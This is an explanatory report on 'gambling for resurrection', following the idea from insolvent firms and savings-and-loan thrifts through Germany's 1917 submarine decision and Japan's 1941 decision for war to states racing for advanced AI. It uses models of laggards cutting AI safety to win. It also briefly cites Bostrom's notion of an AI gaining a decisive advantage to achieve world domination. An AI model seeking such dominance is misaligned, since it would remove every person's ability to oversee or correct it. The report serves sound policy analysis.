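# Winner-take-all beliefs and the incentive to gamble in an AI race between states

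## What gambling for resurrection is and why it needs a payoff that rewards risk

Gambling for resurrection means taking a risk, even though it is bad on average, because it offers the only chance of escaping a likely defeat. Economists used the phrase for insolvent banks before political scientists applied it to losing wars. The same reasoning may apply to states competing to build the most advanced artificial intelligence. A state that expects to lose, and expects the winner to take everything, might conclude that it has nothing left to protect. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the gambler's gains and losses vary with the outcome, which is easiest to see in a firm with too much debt.

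Suppose the firm owes its creditors 100 and holds assets worth 80. Under a safe plan, the assets stay worth 80, the creditors take all of them and the owners get nothing. The owners can instead stake the assets on a project that leaves the firm with 200 with probability 0.2 and with 20 otherwise. The project's average result is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 20 = 56, which is 24 less than the assets are worth now.

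The owners should still prefer the project. If it works, they pay off the debt and keep 100. If it fails, they get nothing, as they would under the safe plan. Their expected stake therefore rises from 0 to 0.2 × 100 = 20. The creditors receive 100 if the project works and 20 if it fails, an average of 36, down from 80 under the safe plan. They lose 44 on average, of which 20 goes to the owners and 24 is lost altogether.

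The example depends on limited liability, the rule that owners of a firm can lose no more than they put in, so that creditors bear any further losses. Without the rule, the owners would have to cover the shortfall themselves, so the safe plan would cost them 20 and the project would cost them 44 on average (a gain of 100 with probability 0.2, a loss of 80 otherwise). They would therefore choose the safe plan. When the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878, its shareholders had unlimited liability, and the failure ruined all but 254 of the 1,200. Limited liability leaves the risk in place and "merely shifts it", as Jensen and Meckling (1976) write in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*.

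### Convex and concave payoffs

The owners receive f(x) when the firm ends up with assets of x, where f(x) is zero up to x = 100 and x − 100 beyond that. This payoff is convex, meaning that it curves or bends upward, so spreading the outcomes around the same average raises its expected value. The creditors receive x up to a maximum of 100. Their payoff is concave, meaning that it has diminishing returns, so the same spreading lowers its expected value.

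Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, defined a spread as a change that moves some probability from the middle of a distribution to both ends while keeping the average the same. They proved that nobody with a concave payoff prefers the spread-out distribution to the original. A convex payoff is a concave one turned upside down, so nobody with a convex payoff prefers the original. They also showed that a larger variance, the usual statistical measure of risk, does not guarantee this ranking.

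Behind the proof lies Jensen's inequality. In words, the average of a convex payoff over uncertain outcomes is at least as large as the payoff from the average outcome:

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

Here X is the uncertain outcome and E denotes the average. The inequality reverses for a concave payoff. In the failing firm, the project's average outcome is 56. A certain outcome of 56 would give the owners f(56) = 0, but the project gives them 20 on average.

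Jensen's inequality compares a gamble with its own average, so it does not show that anyone should accept a gamble whose average is lower than the safe plan's. To separate the effect of risk from the effect of a lower average, imagine a fair version of the project, with a one-in-three chance of reaching 200.

| Plan | Average assets | Owners' expected stake | Creditors' expected stake |
|---|---|---|---|
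| Keep 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 200 with probability 1/3, otherwise 20 | 80 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| 200 with probability 0.2, otherwise 20 | 56 | 20 | 36 |

The fair version spreads out the outcomes without changing their average, and it moves an expected 33.3 from the creditors to the owners. The original project also lowers the average and leaves both sides worse off than the fair version. The owners still take it if it is the only gamble available, because it gives them 20 on average instead of 0.

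The owners make that choice because their payoff is flat around their current position. A certain 80 and a certain 56 are both worth nothing to them, so they lose nothing when the average falls, and any chance of getting past 100 is a gain. Convexity alone does not explain the choice, because an owner whose payoff curved upward only slightly would accept fair bets but turn down most bad ones.

Gambling for resurrection does not require debt. In an example from *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an agent can take a sure payoff of 1 or toss a fair coin to win or lose 10. The toss averages zero, so it is riskier than the sure payoff and worse on average. But an agent that does not bear the loss sees an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 5 on average, so it takes the toss.

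### From indebted firms to losing wars

Jensen and Meckling used this incentive to explain why large firms do not run almost entirely on borrowed money. They argued that nobody will lend $100 million to a business in which the entrepreneur has invested only $10,000, because the entrepreneur would look for projects with very high payoffs and very low odds of success. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money and a very small stake of one's own. In their formal example, two investments have the same total value and differ only in variance. The owners in effect hold an option to buy the firm back from its lenders for the amount of the debt, and that option is worth more when outcomes vary more. Because the total value is fixed, the lenders lose whatever the owners gain by switching to the riskier investment.

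Lenders can anticipate this and pay less for the firm's bonds. Deposit insurance weakens that check, because depositors with a government guarantee have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money. The best-known case is the American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took short-term deposits and made long-term mortgages at fixed rates. A surge in interest rates around 1980 wiped out the industry's net worth. Regulators lacked the money to close the insolvent thrifts and left many open. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, described what followed as systematic "gambling for resurrection": owners of an insolvent thrift had little or nothing to lose from a risky investment, would keep the gains if it paid off, and could leave further losses to the insurance fund and ultimately to taxpayers.

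At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits. Closing them early in 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the whole crisis eventually cost about $160 billion. Robinson's *Savings and Loan Crisis* recounts that in between, thrifts' assets grew by 56 percent in three years, more than twice the rate at banks, as insolvent thrifts offered ever higher interest to attract deposits and put the money into ever riskier projects.

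Economists dispute how much of this was gambling. In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) point out that many thrifts did not have borrowers fill out loan applications, which makes no sense for an owner who hopes the loans will pay off. They argue that owners paid themselves more than the thrift was worth and left it to fail. A looter does not need the loans to pay off, so looting is poor evidence about people who gamble to win.

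Later evidence on banks is less favourable to the theory. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, studied distressed American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 and found that they mostly reduced their risk by slowing their lending, issuing new shares and cutting dividends. This does not refute the arithmetic of the failing firm, because a distressed bank, unlike an insolvent thrift, may still have some equity to protect. But it suggests that distress alone is not enough to make an institution gamble.

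Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to war, where a leader may fight on in a losing war because stopping would mean losing office. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, studied gambles that keep the average outcome fixed, like the fair project above. A commander can create such a gamble by moving soldiers from one part of the front to mass them for a breakthrough elsewhere, which raises the chances of both a great success and a collapse. In their model the payoff is S-shaped, convex at the losing end and concave at the winning end, so the same leader seeks risk when losing and avoids it when winning.

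### The claim about an AI race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain. In a race between states to build such systems, the leader is the state ahead and the laggard is the state behind.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead over others, in technology and in other respects, that is large enough for an AI "to achieve complete world domination". The idea also applies to states. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, interprets him as already including governments among the contestants, alongside computers.

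In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The doctrine ties this power to superintelligence. AGI matters because AI that can do AI research would speed up further progress, so that a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The doctrine also assumes that the builders of a superintelligence will be able to control it.

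The opposite expectation is diffusion, in which a technology and its gains spread to rivals and through economies. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if AI spread as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

This report tests whether belief in a winner-take-all race gives a state the same incentive to gamble that limited liability gives a firm's owners. A laggard that holds this belief expects to lose nearly everything it values if it is defeated, including its security and independence. It therefore sees little more to lose from a failed gamble and a great deal to gain from a successful one. Its payoff is flat across the bad outcomes and rises steeply near victory, like that of the failing firm's owners.

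The analogy is loose in one respect. Limited liability caps owners' losses by law, whatever the owners believe. A state has no such legal cap and no creditors to absorb further losses, though its leaders may gamble with losses that fall mainly on their country. The state's losses are capped only in its own estimate of how bad defeat would be, and that estimate may be wrong.

### Four conditions

Even if the estimate is right, belief in a winner-take-all race makes a bad gamble attractive only when four conditions hold together.

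Gambling for resurrection requires a large gap between the payoffs from winning and losing. If each state's gains rose in proportion to its own progress in AI, a gamble that lowered its average progress would also lower its average gains, so it would not be worth taking. A decisive strategic advantage would create that gap, because almost everything would then depend on who came first.

The state also has to be behind. If the firm had assets of 150 instead of 80, with the same debt and project, the safe plan would leave the owners with 50. The project would still be worth 20 to them, so they would turn it down. With assets of 120, they would be indifferent. Limited liability protects the owners in all these cases, but it changes their decision only when they have little of their own left to lose. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) contains a similar result. A risk-averse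 person with limited liability who has some chance of ending up above the floor still rejects small gambles that lose on average. Someone who is certain to end up at or below the floor loses nothing by accepting any gamble.

Even with nothing to lose, the owners gain from a gamble only if it could raise the firm's assets above its debt. A bet that moves the assets from 80 to either 90 or 70 is useless to them, because neither result covers the debt. Similarly, in a winner-take-all race, a risk that narrows the gap is worth little to the laggard unless it raises the chance of finishing first. How much it raises that chance depends on how capability affects the probability of winning.

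Finally, failure must not be much worse than defeat. Suppose the owners had to pay a fine of D if the project failed, and no fine under the safe plan. The project would then be worth 20 − 0.8D to them, which is positive only when D is below 25. Real firms can face something similar. Kirti (2017) found that US insurers hit hard by the financial crisis pulled back from risk relative to other insurers. The suggested reason is that a failed gamble would destroy their franchise value, which is the value of staying in business. For a laggard in an AI race, the equivalent of the fine is the harm a failed gamble would add to that of losing, such as a war or a loss of control over an AI system that harms every country, including the laggard. If the laggard thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as those outcomes, the added harm is close to zero.

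## Who bears the loss when a state gambles

The failing firm's owners gamble at their creditors' expense, but a state has no creditors. If a government staked its country's wealth on the same project, its people would keep the whole gain or suffer the whole loss, so a government that counted both in full would refuse the gamble.

A state that gambles as a firm's owners do therefore needs something other than limited liability to limit its losses. Its leaders may escape most of the harm, the harm may fall on other countries, or defeat may already be so complete that a failed gamble would add little to it. Only the last of these gives a reason to gamble to a state that acts as a single decision-maker and weighs the gains and losses of its people as a whole.

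### Leaders who would lose office anyway

Davis's *War as a Redistributive Problem* opens with Immanuel Kant's 1795 complaint that rulers go to war lightly because they lose none of their banquets, hunts or country houses by it. Being sheltered from the losses could make a ruler careless about war. The need to stay in office can explain why a ruler would prefer a bad gamble to a safe settlement, which being sheltered does not explain.

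Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures a country's position at the end of a war, and the public removes its leader if it finishes below 50. Stopping now would leave the country at 40. Fighting on has a one in four chance of ending at 70 and otherwise ends at 20, an average of 32.5, so the country does better on average by stopping. But the leader would lose office at either 40 or 20, so only fighting on offers a chance of staying in office.

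Downs and Rocke explain why a public might use such a crude rule. A leader knows far more than the public about a war's prospects, so the public sees only the result and cannot tell whether a decision was sensible when the leader made it. Judging by results deters leaders from starting reckless wars, though it sometimes removes a leader who made the best possible decision in a hard case. It also leads leaders to continue losing wars that a well-informed public would end.

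Goemans and Fey derive a similar incentive without assuming that the public is ignorant. In their model, x is the outcome of a war for the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The leader depends on a group of n supporters. In the simplest version, each backs the leader with probability x, and the leader stays in office if at least half of them do. The leader cares only about staying in office, so an outcome is worth exactly the chance of survival that it brings:

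u(x) = P(V ≥ n/2)

Here V is the number of supporters who back the leader. With 200 supporters, the leader's chance of survival is below 1 percent at x = 0.40, about 9 percent at 0.45, 53 percent at 0.50, 93 percent at 0.55 and above 99 percent at 0.60. The country gains the same amount at each step, but the leader gains little from the first and last steps and a great deal from the middle two. The leader's payoff is therefore S-shaped and convex below the midpoint, even though the country's payoff is a straight line.

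A leader who faces a guaranteed result of 0.40 for the country is almost sure to lose power. An even chance of 0.60 or 0.10 lowers the country's average result to 0.35 but raises the leader's chance of staying in power to about one half. The supporters would do better if they could commit to not punishing a leader who started from a weak position, but after a bad result they have no reason to keep that commitment.

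Goemans and Fey see this incentive in Germany's January 1917 decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines attacked neutral as well as enemy shipping. By then Germany's leaders expected to lose a long war. They also feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy, because they refused to offer workers political reforms instead. The submarines might force Britain to negotiate, but they would probably bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, who had long opposed the plan, compared it to a throw of the dice for Germany's existence. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked him where he expected Germany to be by autumn without the submarines. The United States entered the war in April.

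British leaders knew Germany might launch the submarine campaign and still offered terms they expected it to reject. In the model, a winning state offers its rival enough to prevent a gamble only if the outcome matters more to its own leader's survival than to the rival leader's. Britain's leaders were confident of victory and could reward their supporters by extending the vote, so they let Germany gamble. Goemans and Fey chose this case because it was important and looked like a gamble, and they accept that it cannot replace a test on many wars.

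In the earlier book *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans studied what happened to leaders who lost wars. Democratic leaders usually lost only their office, and repressive dictators could often survive a modest defeat. Leaders of regimes in between, such as imperial Germany, risked exile, prison or death whether the defeat was modest or disastrous. They therefore had the least reason to settle for a small loss.

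Davis points out that domestic gains and losses alone don't explain why a state goes to war, because the government could instead pay the group that would gain. Suppose war would bring arms makers 10 and cost everyone else 30. However much the government favours the arms makers, it could keep the peace, tax everyone else 10 and give the money to them. The arms makers would do as well as in war, and everyone else would lose 10 instead of 30. The arms makers' influence can lead to war only if such transfers are wasteful or politically difficult. If only a quarter of the money arrived, the government would have to take 40 to deliver 10, and war would be the cheaper way to please them. A leader who expects prison is harder to compensate than an arms maker, because a successor can cancel any promise of safety.

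In an AI race, a trailing government might gamble for this reason without believing that the winner takes everything, if its supporters would remove it for losing. The sharp drop in its payoff comes from losing office, so it would exist even if the country's gains rose in proportion to its progress. But the supporters would have to judge the government by its place in the race, and the result would have to arrive while it was still in power.

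### Losses that fall on other countries

Other countries can bear part of the loss when a state gambles, much as the firm's creditors do. Suppose one of ten equal countries can take a risk that brings it 14 with probability 0.5 and otherwise makes every country, including itself, lose 10. On average, that country gains 2, while the ten countries together lose 43. It may well take the risk even though the world as a whole would be better off if it didn't.

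The risk is good on average for the country that takes it, so this is not gambling for resurrection. If the country stood to lose 20 from failure instead of 10, its average result would be a loss of 3 and it would refuse the gamble, however much others stood to lose. Unlike the firm's owners, a country that causes a shared disaster, such as a loss of control over an AI system, suffers its own share of the harm in full. Harm to other countries can therefore explain why a state takes more risk than is good for the world, but not why it would take a gamble that is bad for its own people.

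Other countries can also retaliate. German submarines killed American passengers, and the United States then joined Germany's enemies. A government that expects retaliation has to count some of the harm it does abroad as harm to itself.

### A defeat that leaves little to lose

If defeat means conquest or permanent subjection, a government may see little difference between losing safely and losing after a failed gamble. It expects to suffer most of the loss itself whether or not it gambles. How severe defeat must be for this to hold depends on how severe a disaster the gamble risks.

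Even a state in this position might do better by bargaining with its rival. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, there should normally be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking all of it. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B.

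The argument assumes that states are risk-neutral or risk-averse, so neither would prefer a 50% chance of everything to a certain half. Fearon finds this plausible because a leader who liked such bets would resemble a compulsive gambler and would keep accepting them until the state was gone. Fearon names one possible exception, Hitler.

Belief in a winner-take-all race is a reason to question that assumption, because a state that holds this belief values part of the prize at much less than a proportional part of the whole. Suppose that x dollars are worth only x²/100 to each state, so that half the prize is worth a quarter of the whole. Fighting is still worth 30, but each state now needs about $55 to prefer peace, and two states cannot both have $55 out of $100. If only one state values shares this way, a deal is still possible, because that state would accept $55 and its rival would give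 up as much as $70 to avoid fighting. A convex payoff on one side therefore need not lead to a gamble if the other side can offer enough and its promise is believable.

Such offers are impossible when the prize cannot be divided. If one side must take everything, conceding is worth 0 and fighting is worth 30, whatever the states think of risk. A decisive strategic advantage looks like such a prize, since two rivals cannot both dominate each other. Fearon doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible, because states can add money, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. States that cannot share dominance might still share the income from AI or agree on limits to its use.

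Such deals are worth little if the stronger side can break them later. Suppose two states dispute benefits worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, so having them forever is worth 10. One state would win a war today with probability 0.6, but from next year its chance will be only 0.2. War would do it damage worth 1. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, its rival can give it at most all of this year's benefits, worth 1. From next year the rival will leave it only 0.1 a year, just enough to keep it from fighting, so waiting is worth at most 1.9 in total. Both sides would gain from a promise of more generous treatment, but the rival will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, which may be bad enough to justify war even if nobody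 would ever attack it.

Both states in this example are risk-neutral. The declining state fights because war is better on average than the peace it can expect. It is therefore not gambling for resurrection, even if war looks worse than the peace it has today. A laggard that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage is in a similar position. It may take large risks because it cannot trust the rival's promises, because it sees little left to lose, or both.

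In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) had volunteers bargain in two stages, with power shifting between the stages. When players knew each other's costs of war, 63 percent of games without binding agreements ended in a fight, compared with 17 percent of games with them. Without binding agreements, players whose position had improved broke their earlier agreement 93 percent of the time.

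### Taking risks to avoid a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers a rival explanation. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, and they tend to take risks to avoid a loss. In one experiment with hypothetical sums, 92 percent of participants preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. When the same sums were gains, 80 percent preferred the certain 3,000.

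Nothing caps the loss in that experiment, so someone who loses 4,000 is 1,000 worse off than someone who loses 3,000. The convexity comes from how people feel about losses, whereas Goemans and Fey deliberately leave any psychological taste for risk out of their model. If prospect theory is right, a laggard whose leaders see second place as a loss might gamble while it still has a great deal to lose. Leaders who never expected to come first might accept second place.

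### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had moved into French Indochina in 1940. The United States responded with economic sanctions, including an oil embargo that took effect on 1 August 1941. Japan depended on imported oil to fight. Quek studied the records of meetings before and after the embargo at which Japan's top leaders debated what to do.

In July the leaders accepted that war with the United States and Britain was possible, but nobody proposed a specific plan to attack the Americans. By the conference of 6 September the argument had changed. Suzuki Teiichi, head of the government's planning board, warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even under strict rationing. A paper prepared for the conference argued that concessions would bring only a temporary peace, and that a stronger United States would keep demanding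 more until Japan had to "lie prostrate at the feet of the United States". In November, Prime Minister Tojo Hideki feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

Fearon's account of promises that cannot be kept fits these records well. Japan's leaders thought that their country was growing weaker, that its enemies were growing stronger and that no concession would last. The timing supports this reading, because the argument for an early war became prominent only after the embargo had made the decline obvious. The decline also led them to set a deadline for war, which left little time for diplomacy. Foreign Minister Togo told the November conference that the prospects of a settlement were dim, partly because so little time was left.

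It is less clear that the leaders knowingly took a bet that was bad on average. In September the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told colleagues that Japan had a chance of winning now but might lose that chance by waiting. Wada recounts in *Japanese Perspective of Total War* that the leaders expected a long total war rather than a quick victory, and that they adopted what was arguably their only overall plan for it on 15 November, about three weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to *Planning for War*, Japan's elite staff officers had studied its weakness against the United States and then ignored what they had learned. These officers may simply have misjudged the odds, rather than knowingly accepting poor ones as someone who gambles for resurrection does.

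The records also show that the leaders expected peace to end Japan's standing as a great power, its freedom of action and eventually its ability to resist American demands. They did not describe a peace that would destroy Japan's cities or kill its people, so the country still had a great deal to lose materially. The leaders may have valued great-power status so highly that life without it seemed hardly better than defeat in war. Or, as prospect theory suggests, they may have taken the empire as their reference point and been unwilling to accept its decline. Either attitude could have led to the same speeches, so the records are not enough to tell the two apart.

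Quek used only official records, and these show even less about whether the leaders were protecting their own positions, because a minister would hardly have argued in them for war in order to keep his job. An army representative took the notes, which may have tilted them towards the military's concerns. Goemans and Fey suggest that their model may also apply to Pearl Harbor, but they do not work through that case as they do Germany's.

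The leaders suffered when the gamble failed. Sugiyama Gen, the army's chief of staff, killed himself in 1945, Nagano died while on trial, and the Allies hanged Tojo in 1948, although the emperor kept his throne. But most of the loss fell on people who had no say in the decision. About three million Japanese died, and many more people died in China and the other countries Japan invaded. American bombing burned most of Japan's large cities. The country lost its empire and spent almost seven years under foreign occupation, a far worse outcome than the third-class status Tojo had feared.

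## How a winner-take-all prize rewards risk-taking by the side that is behind

Even a state that bears all its own losses can gain from a bad gamble if only the winner gets a prize. Suppose for now that a failed gamble cannot cause a disaster, so the worst possible result is losing the race. Two states compete, and whichever has made more progress in AI at the end gets a prize worth V, while the other gets nothing.

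The laggard expects to finish g units behind. Luck can move the final gap either way, and it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the results spread. The laggard wins if luck moves the gap by more than g in its favour, which happens with probability

1 − Φ(g/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a result on the bell curve is less than z standard deviations above the average. A larger σ makes g/σ smaller, which raises the laggard's chance.

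With g = 2 and σ = 1, the laggard needs luck of more than two standard deviations and wins 2.3 percent of the time. If it switches to a research programme that doubles the spread without changing its average progress, it needs only one standard deviation, and its chance rises to 15.9 percent. If the riskier programme is also slower, so that the laggard expects to finish 3 units behind, the laggard's chance is 1 − Φ(3/2), or 6.7 percent. Choosing this slower programme would be gambling for resurrection, because it reduces the laggard's expected progress but almost triples its chance of winning compared with the safe programme.

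| Laggard's programme | Expected gap | Spread (σ) | Laggard wins | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Risky, equally fast on average | 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Risky and slower on average | 3 | 2 | 6.7% | 93.3% |

The further behind the laggard is, the more average progress it will give up for risk. A gamble that raises the spread from σ₁ to σ₂ and lowers average progress by c units helps whenever c is below g × (σ₂/σ₁ − 1). If the gamble doubles the spread, that limit equals g, so a laggard 2 units behind gains if it gives up less than 2 units of average progress. A state that is level gains nothing from more spread. As σ grows, the laggard's chance of winning approaches 50 percent but never reaches it.

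The size of the prize, V, does not affect this choice, because V multiplies the chance of winning under every programme. V does matter once progress has some value of its own. Suppose each unit of progress is worth 1 to the laggard, whoever wins. By choosing the slower gamble, the laggard gives up one unit of progress and adds 4.4 percentage points to its chance of winning, so the gamble is worth taking only if V is above about 23. A laggard that believes the winner takes everything puts V far above any such threshold, so it would take the gamble.

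### Why the leader prefers safety

The same prize gives the leader a reason to avoid risk. With σ = 1, a state's chance of winning depends on its expected lead as follows:

| Expected lead | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.1% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.9% |

A state's chance of winning rises faster and faster as its position improves, until the states are level, and then more and more slowly. The curve is therefore S-shaped, convex for the side behind and concave for the side ahead. An even bet that moves a state's position one unit up or down would raise the chance of a state 2 units behind from 2.3 percent to 8 percent, the average of 15.9 percent if it wins the bet and 0.1 percent if it loses. The same bet would lower the chance of a state 2 units ahead from 97.7 percent to 92 percent. The wartime leader's payoff in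 Goemans and Fey's model has the same shape, but there the shape comes from the leader's need to keep supporters, not from the contest itself.

Economists have found the same pattern in longer races. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* recommends that contestants maximize variability when in a weak position and minimize it when in a strong one, though an intermediate level is best in some contests.

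In the single-finish calculation, a state that is exactly level has a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the spread, so it has no reason to seek or avoid risk. But it may have a reason to take risks in a continuing race. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models such a race, in which the players' choices change the variance of the gap between them but not its average. Patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks while neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant.

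### Choosing a different path from the leader

A laggard can also increase the spread of possible outcomes by using a different method from the leader. If both states rely on the same method, its success or failure affects them equally and doesn't change the gap between them. The leader therefore wants to copy the laggard's method, which the laggard wants to prevent.

Suppose one round remains, the laggard is one step behind, and a coin toss decides the winner if the states finish level. Method A moves a state forward one step with probability 0.6, and method B with probability 0.4. If both states choose the same method, either both advance or neither does, and the laggard loses. If the leader chooses A and the laggard chooses B, the laggard catches up only when B works and A fails. The probability of this is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so after the coin toss the laggard has an 8 percent chance of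 winning. With the methods swapped, its chance would be 18 percent.

A leader who could predict the laggard's choice would copy it, so both states have to randomise. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing how often it picks each method, the laggard chooses the worse method 69 percent of the time and the leader chooses the better one 69 percent of the time. The laggard wins about 5.5 percent of the time, but would never win if both states always made the same choice. The leader still advances in 54 percent of rounds and the laggard in 46 percent, so the gap grows on average.

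Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, proved a similar result for an endless race in which two players choose between two methods. If the methods are almost equally promising and the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard accepts a lower chance of success to differ from the leader, so it falls further behind on average. If one method is much better, both players use it, because in a long race the laggard also loses by falling further behind. Cabral compares this to match racing in sailing, where the leading boat copies its only rival's moves. The best strategy is much more complicated with several boats, and Cabral suspects the same is true of research races with more than two players.

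By this logic, a state that is behind in AI has reason to bet on an approach the leader has neglected, even if that approach looks somewhat less promising. Copying the leader's methods would limit how far the state could fall behind, but would also make it unlikely to overtake the leader.

### Gambles that are risky but do not win

Taking more risk helps only if it makes winning more likely, and some risky plans make it less likely. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, asked whether winner-take-all contests would lead a population to evolve a taste for risk. They compared a safe plan that always scores 1 with two gambles that also average 1. One gamble scores 1.5 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, so it beats the safe plan two times out of three. The other scores 2.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.25 otherwise, so it loses to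 the safe plan two times out of three.

Nobody starts behind in these games. If a laggard's safe plan scores 1 and its rival is certain to score 2, the ranking of the gambles changes. The gamble with a top score of 1.5 can no longer win, while the one with a top score of 2.5 wins a third of the time. If the rival is certain to score 1.2, both gambles can win, and the one that reaches 1.5 is twice as likely to. A laggard's best gamble is therefore the one most likely to close its gap, which need not be the one with the most extreme results.

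A safe choice is less likely to win against more rivals. A safe score of 1 has a two-in-three chance of beating a single rival who takes the 2.5 gamble, but only a 2.6 percent chance of beating nine such rivals, since all nine have to fail. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in large enough groups, where winners pass on their choices, the plan with the best chances of very high scores takes over, though this need not happen in pairs. A race between two states has the fewest possible contestants, so the case for risk depends more on being behind than on the prize going to one winner.

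### Decisiveness and the size of the prize

The decisiveness of a race is how strongly a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. It is easy to confuse with the prize, which is how much better it is to win than to lose. A sprint between a fast runner and a slow one is decisive even if the winner gets only a ribbon, while a lottery can have a huge prize without being decisive, since skill doesn't affect who wins.

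Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the two apart. They use a contest function, a rule that turns the contestants' performance into chances of winning. If the states' performances are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, each state wins half the time, whatever its performance. A state that is 0.5 behind wins 38 percent of the time at m = 1, 7.6 percent at m = 5 and 0.7 percent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100 percent. Plotted against the performance gap, the chance of winning forms an S-shaped curve, as in the bell-curve version, and a high m corresponds to a low σ. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach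 that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one.

Even if the prize stays the same, a gamble is less attractive to the laggard when the race already depends heavily on luck. The slower gamble in the first table adds 3 to the variance, σ², and reduces average progress by one unit. When σ starts at 1, the gamble raises the chance of winning for a laggard 2 units behind from 2.3 to 6.7 percent. In a much less decisive race, with σ starting at 4, the same laggard already has a 30.9 percent chance. The gamble then raises σ only to 4.4 and lowers that chance to 24.6 percent, so the laggard should refuse it.

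The prize enters the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues separately. Winning safely is worth 1, a shared disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the cost of defeat (their term is enmity). Each state has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which leaves it with performance k = x − s. The winner then deploys its technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes the disaster. State 1 therefore expects

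s₁ × P(1 wins) + (1 − e) × s₂ × P(2 wins)

In this model, a state that cuts safety improves its average performance, unlike a laggard that accepts slower average progress in exchange for a wider spread of outcomes. The state that cuts safety is gambling on whether the technology will work after it wins the race.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness (m), because cutting safety then increases the chance of winning by more. If states do not know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises with m wherever there is any risk. If they do know, the risk in simulations rises steeply with m, then falls slightly once m is above 20. As m approaches zero, no state cuts safety, however large the prize.

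Emery-Xu and colleagues find this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It then spent heavily to build one faster, and eventually ran the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by then and had more to lose from a German victory, so decisiveness alone cannot explain the change.

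*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives an example of changing the prize without changing the contest. It studies competing AI firms that promise to donate part of any enormous profits, using an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which the highest performer always wins. Suppose the loss from defeat is 0.9 and the leader's capability is 0.45 above its rival's. The laggard can close the gap by cutting safety, so the leader lowers its own safety to 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 to stay in front, which leaves a 50 percent risk of disaster. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes that they value at 80 percent of winning, the effective loss from defeat falls to 0.5. The highest performer still wins, but the leader's safety rises to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 and the risk falls to 10 percent.

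### What the rivals know about each other

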